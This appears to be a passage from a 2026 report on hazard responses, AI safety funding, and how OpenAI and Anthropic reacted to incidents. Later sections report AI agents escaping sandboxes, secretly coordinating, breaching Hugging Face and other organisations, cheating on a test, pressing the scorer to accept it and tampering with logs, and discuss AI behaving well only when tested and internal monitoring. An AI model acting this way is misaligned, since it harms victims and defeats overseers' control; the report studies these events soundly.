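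V = a + b₁D + b₂R + b₃P + b₄V₀

where V is the share of the vote for the president's party, V₀ is its share in the previous election, and D, R and P measure disaster damage, relief and preparedness over the three years before the election. They measured each of these three as ln(dollars per person + 1), which keeps a few very large sums from dominating the results. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

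Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent nationally. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presidents may send money where they expect to win votes, which could bias these estimates, and the controls only partly correct for this.

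Over the same period, relief spending grew from $5 to $68 per person per election cycle. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, although it rose to $3.55 if firefighting grants, which were mostly a response to terrorism, are included.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that disaster preparedness saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase in spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next election cycle. They valued that reduction at $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later years, discounted for interest and depreciation, they put the total at about $15 per dollar.

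This estimate of the return is probably too high. The calculation applies the 0.105% to damage in the whole country, but only 35% of the county records show any preparedness money in a given cycle, and a 1% increase does nothing for a county that receives none. If the counties that benefit suffer half of the damage, the return is closer to $3.70 per cycle, which would still be very good. Healy and Malhotra also point out that an extra project would be worth somewhat less than the average one if the government already funds the most urgent ones.

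Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so slow results do not seem to be the main reason preparedness wins so few votes. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. AI safety benefits everyone but pays no one directly, so politicians may win few votes by funding it.

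Later work by Bechtel and Mannino gives more reason for hope. It found that the main obstacle to funding preparedness was that people lacked information about its advantages over relief, or misunderstood them, as Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports. It also found that people who had lived through natural disasters were no more willing than others to fund preparedness. An AI accident might therefore lead people to demand compensation rather than prevention, unless someone explains what prevention would have achieved.

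### Accidents that made an industry safer

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Little radiation escaped, and a presidential commission traced the accident mainly to poor training, procedures and attitudes. By December, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Insurers later took its ratings into account when they set premiums. Fewer breakdowns also meant more revenue, as US reactors went from producing less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s.

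The nuclear industry had received a warning 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a valve stuck open, and operators, misled by their instruments, shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to alert other plants, but it did not. At Three Mile Island, a valve of the same kind stuck open and operators made the same mistake.

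The improvement also had limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. Regulators had let the owner delay the shutdown for the inspection that found the damage.

Aviation has an even stronger record of learning from crashes, but a clear warning can still fail to prevent another one when a profitable product is at stake. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, US regulators estimated that the model might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. They sent pilots instructions and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

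### How AI differs from these hazards

CFCs stayed the same between 1974 and 1987, so scientists had time to understand them. AI changes every few months, and a safety test designed for one year's systems may miss what the next year's can do. Viruses evolve but do not plan, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

The nearest precedent for an AI system that behaves well only when tested is Volkswagen's emissions software. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. It took about six years to catch software that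 could deceive in only one way, which is a reason to monitor AI systems in ordinary use as well as in tests.

Profit incentives further weaken the comparison with ozone. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company. A frontier AI developer is more like an oil company, because if it gave up its most capable systems, it would lose the product its business depends on.

AI is easier to control than most of these hazards in two ways. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and they are easier to regulate than the billions of people who burn fuel. A developer can also switch off a system within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, whereas some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. The developer loses that ability once copies of the system are running on computers it does not control.

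### What the record leaves out

Human extinction would leave no one to record it, so the historical record would contain no extinctions of humanity even if past risks had been high. This makes humanity's survival so far weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though philosophers dispute how much weaker. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative because people survive to study them, but they may be of little use for judging a danger from which humanity could not recover.

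Successful prevention distorts the record in another way. Suppose experts warn of 20 disasters, 10 of which would happen if nobody acted, and prevention stops eight of those 10. People then see two disasters and 18 warnings that came to nothing. They may conclude that experts are wrong 90% of the time, even though half the warnings were correct. This makes the argument over Y2K hard to settle.

Hindsight makes societies look worse at handling hazards than they were. After an accident, investigators look for earlier warnings, and in a large organisation they usually find one, like the memo about Davis-Besse. Nobody collects the warnings about accidents that never happened, so it is hard to know how many false alarms a manager would have had to act on to catch the real warning. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember great successes and failures better than ordinary, muddled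 responses.

### What to expect for AI

Given these cases, people are very unlikely to do nothing about AI. The cases suggest that people will respond strongly to harms that customers notice and a few companies can fix cheaply. Efforts to prevent a rare catastrophe are likely to be weaker, because the people who pay for them may never be able to show that they worked. Such spending is also the easiest to cut after a few years without an incident.

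In these cases, a worse disaster did not always bring a bigger reform. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time but changed the nuclear industry within nine months, whereas Covid-19 killed millions and the treaty it prompted is still not open for signature. One likely reason is that nuclear companies believed another accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a selfish reason to make its rivals safer. AI developers would be in the same position if the public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident. If customers instead switched to competitors, those competitors would profit from the accident and have less reason to help prevent the next one.

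Earlier hazards also differ in whether people had to suffer before they acted. Governments limited CFCs, and companies fixed the Y2K bug, before either problem had done much harm. But ozone negotiators had a striking measurement in the hole over Antarctica, and companies knew the date of the Y2K problem. AI has no such date, and experts still disagree about which measurements would show that a catastrophe was near.

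Even a response as fast as the Montreal Protocol may be too slow for AI. Countries signed the protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. If AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 220-fold in that time. Negotiators working at that pace would have to write a treaty for AI systems that did not exist when they began.

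## Money, people and computing power spent on AI safety

Donors can act much faster than treaty negotiators. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on the subject, 12 days after first discussing the idea. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

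In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that the organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September the organisation had changed its plan, and it gave two main reasons for speeding up. Progress in AI had convinced its staff that very powerful systems might arrive within a few years, and the organisation wanted research groups to be ready for a surge in donations from other donors.

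### What donors give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the main donors. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, is itself one of the smaller funders listed. The table uses the bulletin's figures as of November 1, combines the five smallest funders and adds column totals.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own plan |
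| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from a June announcement of over $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The most it plans to give in all its fields |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Results of its main grant round |
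| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Mostly estimates, some extrapolated from ten months |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

On these figures, giving more than triples in a year. The weakest figure is for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November it had not published a list of the grants it described in June. Manifund cites a report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, but that covers all its programmes, including medical research. Its AI programme also covers biological threats, cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. If we exclude the foundation and hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, the 2026 total is still about $1.39 billion, two and a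 half times the 2025 figure.

Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is $58 million lower than Manifund's. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which supports work on global catastrophic risks more generally. For 2026, those lists showed only about $287 million and left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Outsiders cannot check most of the expected $1 billion until Coefficient Giving publishes more of its grants.

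A commitment can also cover more than one year of spending. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, will receive over $70 million across two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million across three. For illustration, if Coefficient Giving's grantees spent half of each year's commitments at once and half the year after, they would spend about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Spending would grow nearly as fast as commitments, but in 2026 it would be a third lower than that year's commitments.

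Some money may appear in the table twice, because funders give to one another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants. The overlaps we can calculate add up to less than $20 million, about 1% of the 2026 total.

Adding what research groups receive to what funders give would make double counting worse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports money from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, among others. Schmidt Sciences also paid into the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same dollar could therefore appear in the accounts of Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and FAR.AI.

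Giving is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Newer donations depend heavily on the AI boom, most obviously those from the OpenAI Foundation. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore shrink safety budgets even if AI systems remained just as dangerous.

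### What governments spend

In October 2025 Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) £66 million that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, but inflation would have gradually reduced the budget's real value.

A year later the government added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period, but if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The same government budget set aside £40 million for a new unit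 to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those two years, an AI time horizon doubling every seven months would have grown about tenfold. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution would fund CAISI at its current budget for 16 years.

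Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. The US government also funds safety work through two research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, whose joint programme is offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

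The Alignment Project, which the British institute set up to fund research, has over £27 million. Some of this is private money, from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, so counting it all as public would overstate government spending. Manifund found no published breakdown.

### What companies reveal

The donors' table leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, which may spend a lot. The 77% rise in OpenAI's documented safety work does not show how large that work is, or whether it grew as fast as the company's other research. If a company's safety staff rose from 100 to 177 while its other research staff rose from 1,000 to 2,000, safety's share of the research staff would fall from 9% to 8%.

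Computing power would be a better guide to a company's priorities than staff numbers. Safety researchers need to train and test many versions of a model, often on the same chips that other teams want for the next product. A company could hire a hundred safety researchers and still give them too few chips to do their work. In 2023 OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. To check whether it kept that promise, outsiders would have needed regular reports of how much each team used.

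Any such account would still depend on what the company counted as safety. If it counted work that customers want anyway, such as training a model not to invent legal cases, the total could double without any more research into whether the model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

Gifts to outside researchers are easier to see, but small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities founded the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 and put just over $10 million into it. Manifund reports that the fund had distributed most of this by the end of 2025 and now seems to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued this at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, although providing the chips may cost it much less than customers would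 pay for them.

### People and papers

The AI safety field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, according to one tally of organisations and their employees. Most of the growth was in policy and other non-technical work, which went from 100 people to 500, while the number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600. These are rough estimates and predate the large grants of 2026.

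Safety papers are harder to count, because authors and readers disagree about what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. That period ended just as chatbots became popular, so the share may be quite different now.

Estimates of growth in AI safety research depend heavily on whether they include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF began partly as safety research and is now a standard way to make chatbots helpful. One search of a large preprint archive found 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting them all as safety research would show enormous growth, but most of that growth is ordinary product development. The same search found that papers on interpretability,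 the effort to explain what happens inside a model, rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. That is better evidence of growing interest in safety, although interpretability also has commercial uses.

### Safety giving next to data centres

For comparison with the donors' money, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. Much of this pays for AI chips and the data centres that hold them.

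| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charitable giving for AI safety | $566M | $1,852M | 3.3 times |
| Capital spending by four companies | $410B | $725B | 1.8 times |
| Giving as a share of capital spending | 0.14% | 0.26% | 1.9 times |

The share nearly doubles but stays far below 1%. If giving and capital spending both kept growing at these rates, the share would not pass 1% until 2029. The more cautious estimate of 2026 giving, $1.39 billion, puts that year's share at 0.19%.

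This comparison understates safety spending in some ways. Most people who use data centres are sending email, storing files or using a chatbot, and companies would need the buildings for this even if they never trained a better model. If a tenth of the $725 billion supported the development of more capable AI (an invented share), donors' giving would equal about 2.6% of that part. The comparison also leaves out public money and the companies' own safety work. If AI companies employed 1,000 safety staff at $2 million each, including pay and computing power, that would add $2 billion, more than all the donors give together, and bring safety spending to about 0.53% of the full $725 billion.

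Safety may also need less money than capability, because a team can often test a model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. This is less true of monitoring, because a company that checks everything its AI agents do has to spend more as customers run more of them.

But the comparison can also overstate safety's share of spending. It counts only four companies' capital spending, so it leaves out other developers' data centres and the salaries of everyone who works on capability. Much of the $1.85 billion will also not pay for alignment research or monitoring. Macroscopic's $100 million, for example, covers all its interests, including animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but the 2025 total was less than 0.04% of the four companies' capital spending that year.

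The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether safety spending is sufficient. That depends on what the money buys, and economists differ widely on how much to spend. Donors' expected giving in 2026 is a tiny fraction of Jones's target of 1% of GDP or more, but it already exceeds the yearly spending in the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, which totals at most $10 billion over ten years.

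### Is safety catching up?

Growth rates are easier to compare than levels because they do not need a common unit. The table converts each change into a doubling time, assuming steady growth.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI time horizon, latest estimate | 2026 | 3.6 months |
| AI time horizon, METR's original estimate | 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| Donors' giving, all listed funders | 2025–2026 | 7 months |
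| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024–2026 | 9 months |
| OpenAI's documented safety work | January–September 2026 | 10 months |
| Capital spending by four companies | 2025–2026 | 15 months |
| All safety workers | 2022–2025 | 25 months |
| Technical safety researchers | 2022–2025 | 36 months |
| CAISI's budget | Fiscal 2024–2026 | No growth |

Donors' giving is catching up with data-centre spending. It is growing about as fast as the time horizon did until 2025, but only about half as fast as the latest estimate for the horizon. The seven-month doubling time for giving is based on a single year and depends partly on money that donors had not yet paid out by November.

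The number of people working on AI safety was growing much more slowly than the money spent on it is now. Even at METR's original rate, the time horizon grew about 35-fold in the three years it took the number of technical safety researchers to double. Safety research need not grow 35-fold to keep pace, since one good test may work on many models and kinds of task. But a longer task gives an agent more chances to do something harmful and takes a person longer to check. Twice as many researchers are therefore unlikely to be enough, unless each can do far more than before.

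AI tools may help safety research catch up with capability research. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that better models had made experiments on safety more practical, and agents can now do some of the programming. If a researcher with AI agents does the work of three people, counting researchers misses most of the growth in safety work. But the same tools also speed up capability research, so they narrow the gap only if they speed up safety research more.

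### How fast the field can use the money

Giving can keep tripling every year only if somebody can spend the money well. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time. By Manifund's count, 43 of its employees work on its AI grant teams, so granting a billion dollars would mean about $23 million per employee. One way to cope is to make bigger grants, and its publicly listed grants averaged $1.8 million in 2025 and $3.3 million in 2026, excluding the $160 million for Resolution. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

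Bigger and faster grants save a funder's time, but they leave more of the choice of projects to recipients and give staff less time to spot weak ideas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had trouble of this kind in 2026, when it expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the fund admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects its evaluators recommended did not get funding through that process.

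AI safety is short of grantmakers, but some good projects also lack money. In 2026 Manifund's grantmaking.ai offered $1 million to small projects and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. MATS, which trains newcomers for careers in AI safety, admits 4–7% of its applicants. The field seems to have plenty of people who want to do the work, but too few who can choose among them, teach them and lead new teams.

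The number of experienced researchers is hard to increase quickly because newcomers need supervision and time to learn. Suppose each experienced researcher can supervise two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs two years to become experienced. If everyone supervises and nobody leaves, 100 experienced researchers become 300 after two years, doubling about every 15 months. Even under these generous assumptions, their number grows only about half as fast as donors' giving in 2026. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year. A single organisation can do this by hiring from others, but the whole field cannot.

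When money grows faster than the supply of skilled people, some of it goes into higher pay. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that some candidates for its grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company, and that he expected to help other safety organisations pay more. Higher pay may be necessary to attract good people, but it makes spending grow faster than the amount of work done. If a field's spending triples while the cost of each researcher rises by half, it gets only twice as much research. Governments find it even harder to compete on pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because model testers can easily earn more in private companies.

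Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power, which is easier to buy than experience. But outside researchers with plenty of chips still cannot study a model that its developer will not show them. The British government's new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits pay for use of the models but do not by themselves give the laboratory permission to inspect how the companies trained them or what the models do inside the companies.

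The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies, in which rivals would help check each other for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment before release. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the fund, has promised at least $5 million. Even $20 million is tiny next to the value of a frontier developer's secrets, so the prize will probably work only if the companies already want inspections for other reasons.

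## What AI developers did as risks became visible

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but only after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. We would expect something like this if Barnett is right that visible danger brings a response. The best test of that claim so far is to compare what the two companies promised before any serious incident with what they did afterwards.

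### Promises made before anything went wrong

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power over four years to a team working on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. About ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it the promised share and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

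The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years (a hypothetical figure), the pledged amount would be only 2% of it by the end.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish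 safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks from its models.

The argument is coherent, and Armstrong's model of a race shows why it would persuade a company with a close rival. But it removes the promise to pause in a close race, when the promise would matter most, because a company far ahead loses little by pausing. In 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. It said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

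Developers gave up little by making either promise, and they reversed both when keeping them became difficult. This supports the pessimists, but neither reversal followed an accident, so they are weak evidence of how a company behaves once a danger is obvious.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had some warning that its newer models would not stay within their limits. In a July 2026 post, it described an internal model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the edge of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run. The new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out. In one case, according to IT Brief UK, it probed other employees' computing resources for no good reason. OpenAI suspended the model's internal use, added controls and then allowed limited use again, so it had already accepted some delay because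 of behaviour that only its own staff had seen.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents used a shared software service to communicate with one another in ways the company had not expected. In early July, agents compromised the same service and caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed these and other warning signs and failed to act on them.

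On 11 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The company caught and contained the attack by 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It said so the next day, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

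METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

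This was the kind of warning shot optimists hope for. It did limited damage and showed many systems coordinating against their developer's wishes while people could still switch them off. It also showed that OpenAI was not watching closely. The victim noticed first, and OpenAI took at least seven weeks from the first signs in May to trace the attack to its own agents.

Outsiders know this much because OpenAI gave investigators access on terms it set. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on a forum called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

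### How long the incidents stayed hidden

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI did. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

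OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. This time the company stopped the run itself.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public knew | Start to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | At least three months |
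| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July (attack known from 16 July) | 10 days |
| OpenAI's agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days or less |

In July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked another company. In September, after widening its monitoring, it caught a much smaller violation immediately. The wider monitoring may explain the faster detection, but a single quick detection could also be luck.

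The table also omits undiscovered incidents, and old ones are still coming to light. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists an intrusion into an Australian government website among the later admissions. It also mentions a lawsuit in which California counts 80 incidents at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any incident from the spring that OpenAI discovered only in that review went unnoticed for months, so the typical delay is probably longer than the two OpenAI cases in the table suggest.

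METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what in a model's training had led to the worst ones.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed the blocked work piece by piece and let some of it resume. The larger decisions followed over about ten weeks.

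| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | Classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
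| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the internet, and began a wider pause |
| 28 September | Was reported to have shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training its most capable models |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed |

OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. Agents get tools and many chances to misuse them during reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within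 30 minutes that a high-priority alarm is false.

OpenAI said this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If a batch of tests runs on 1,000 chips, checking it takes roughly 200 more. Unlike the two-week pause, the monitoring is ongoing, and it needs more computing power as the company monitors more work. It is arguably a larger commitment than the pause, though a company could quietly trim it later. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but that was for research into unsolved problems, while the new monitoring catches bad behaviour in the systems OpenAI already has.

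OpenAI's August and September pauses were short, totalling about 25 days. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures. If all progress had stopped during the pauses, and AI time horizons otherwise doubled every 3.6 months, those time horizons would have ended up about 15% shorter than without the pauses. The real effect was probably smaller, because each pause covered only part of the company's work.

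The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI began selling the model two days after classing it at the highest danger level in its own framework, and less than eight weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it first sold the model only to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These limits address misuse by customers but do much less about what a model might do inside the company, where the breach started.

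An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then suspended all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

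OpenAI resumed frontier model training 11 days after pausing it over security concerns. During the pause, it set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to results quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used and reported that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

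OpenAI kept its promise in that it added safeguards before it resumed training, but it alone decided when they were good enough. The public learned of the restart 22 days later, when training had already run for twice as long as it had been paused. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

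OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive single step a developer took in response to risk. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The decision did not end the Astra line, since Hong's test of AI systems on Epoch AI's office work included a GPT-6.2 Astra.

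### Anthropic and Meta

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had also halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and reassigned about 150 engineers. Reassigning people is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than announcing new jobs, because it takes them away from other work. How much Anthropic gave up depends on how long the engineers stay in their new roles, and on whether they had been building products or already doing work close to safety.

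Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, but it still paused part of its training after its models caused real trouble. OpenAI, which had not honoured its earlier pledge of computing power, also stopped training that it had wanted to continue. Both companies' formal promises were poor predictors of their behaviour, since they sometimes did less than they had promised and sometimes more. Anyone judging them by their written policies in the spring of 2026 would probably have expected them to do less than they did that summer.

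Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, pointing to Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That works if the company that waits is the one that would have caused the harm, but it gives a cautious company no assurance that its rivals will also wait.

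### From a call to slow down to evaluators in the office

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry, where employees wrote an open letter about the speed of development, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one it could carry out alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

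Neither company promised to unilaterally build less capable systems or slow down. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up over the past year. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still speed up while it waits for the others, as one would expect from the models of racing firms.

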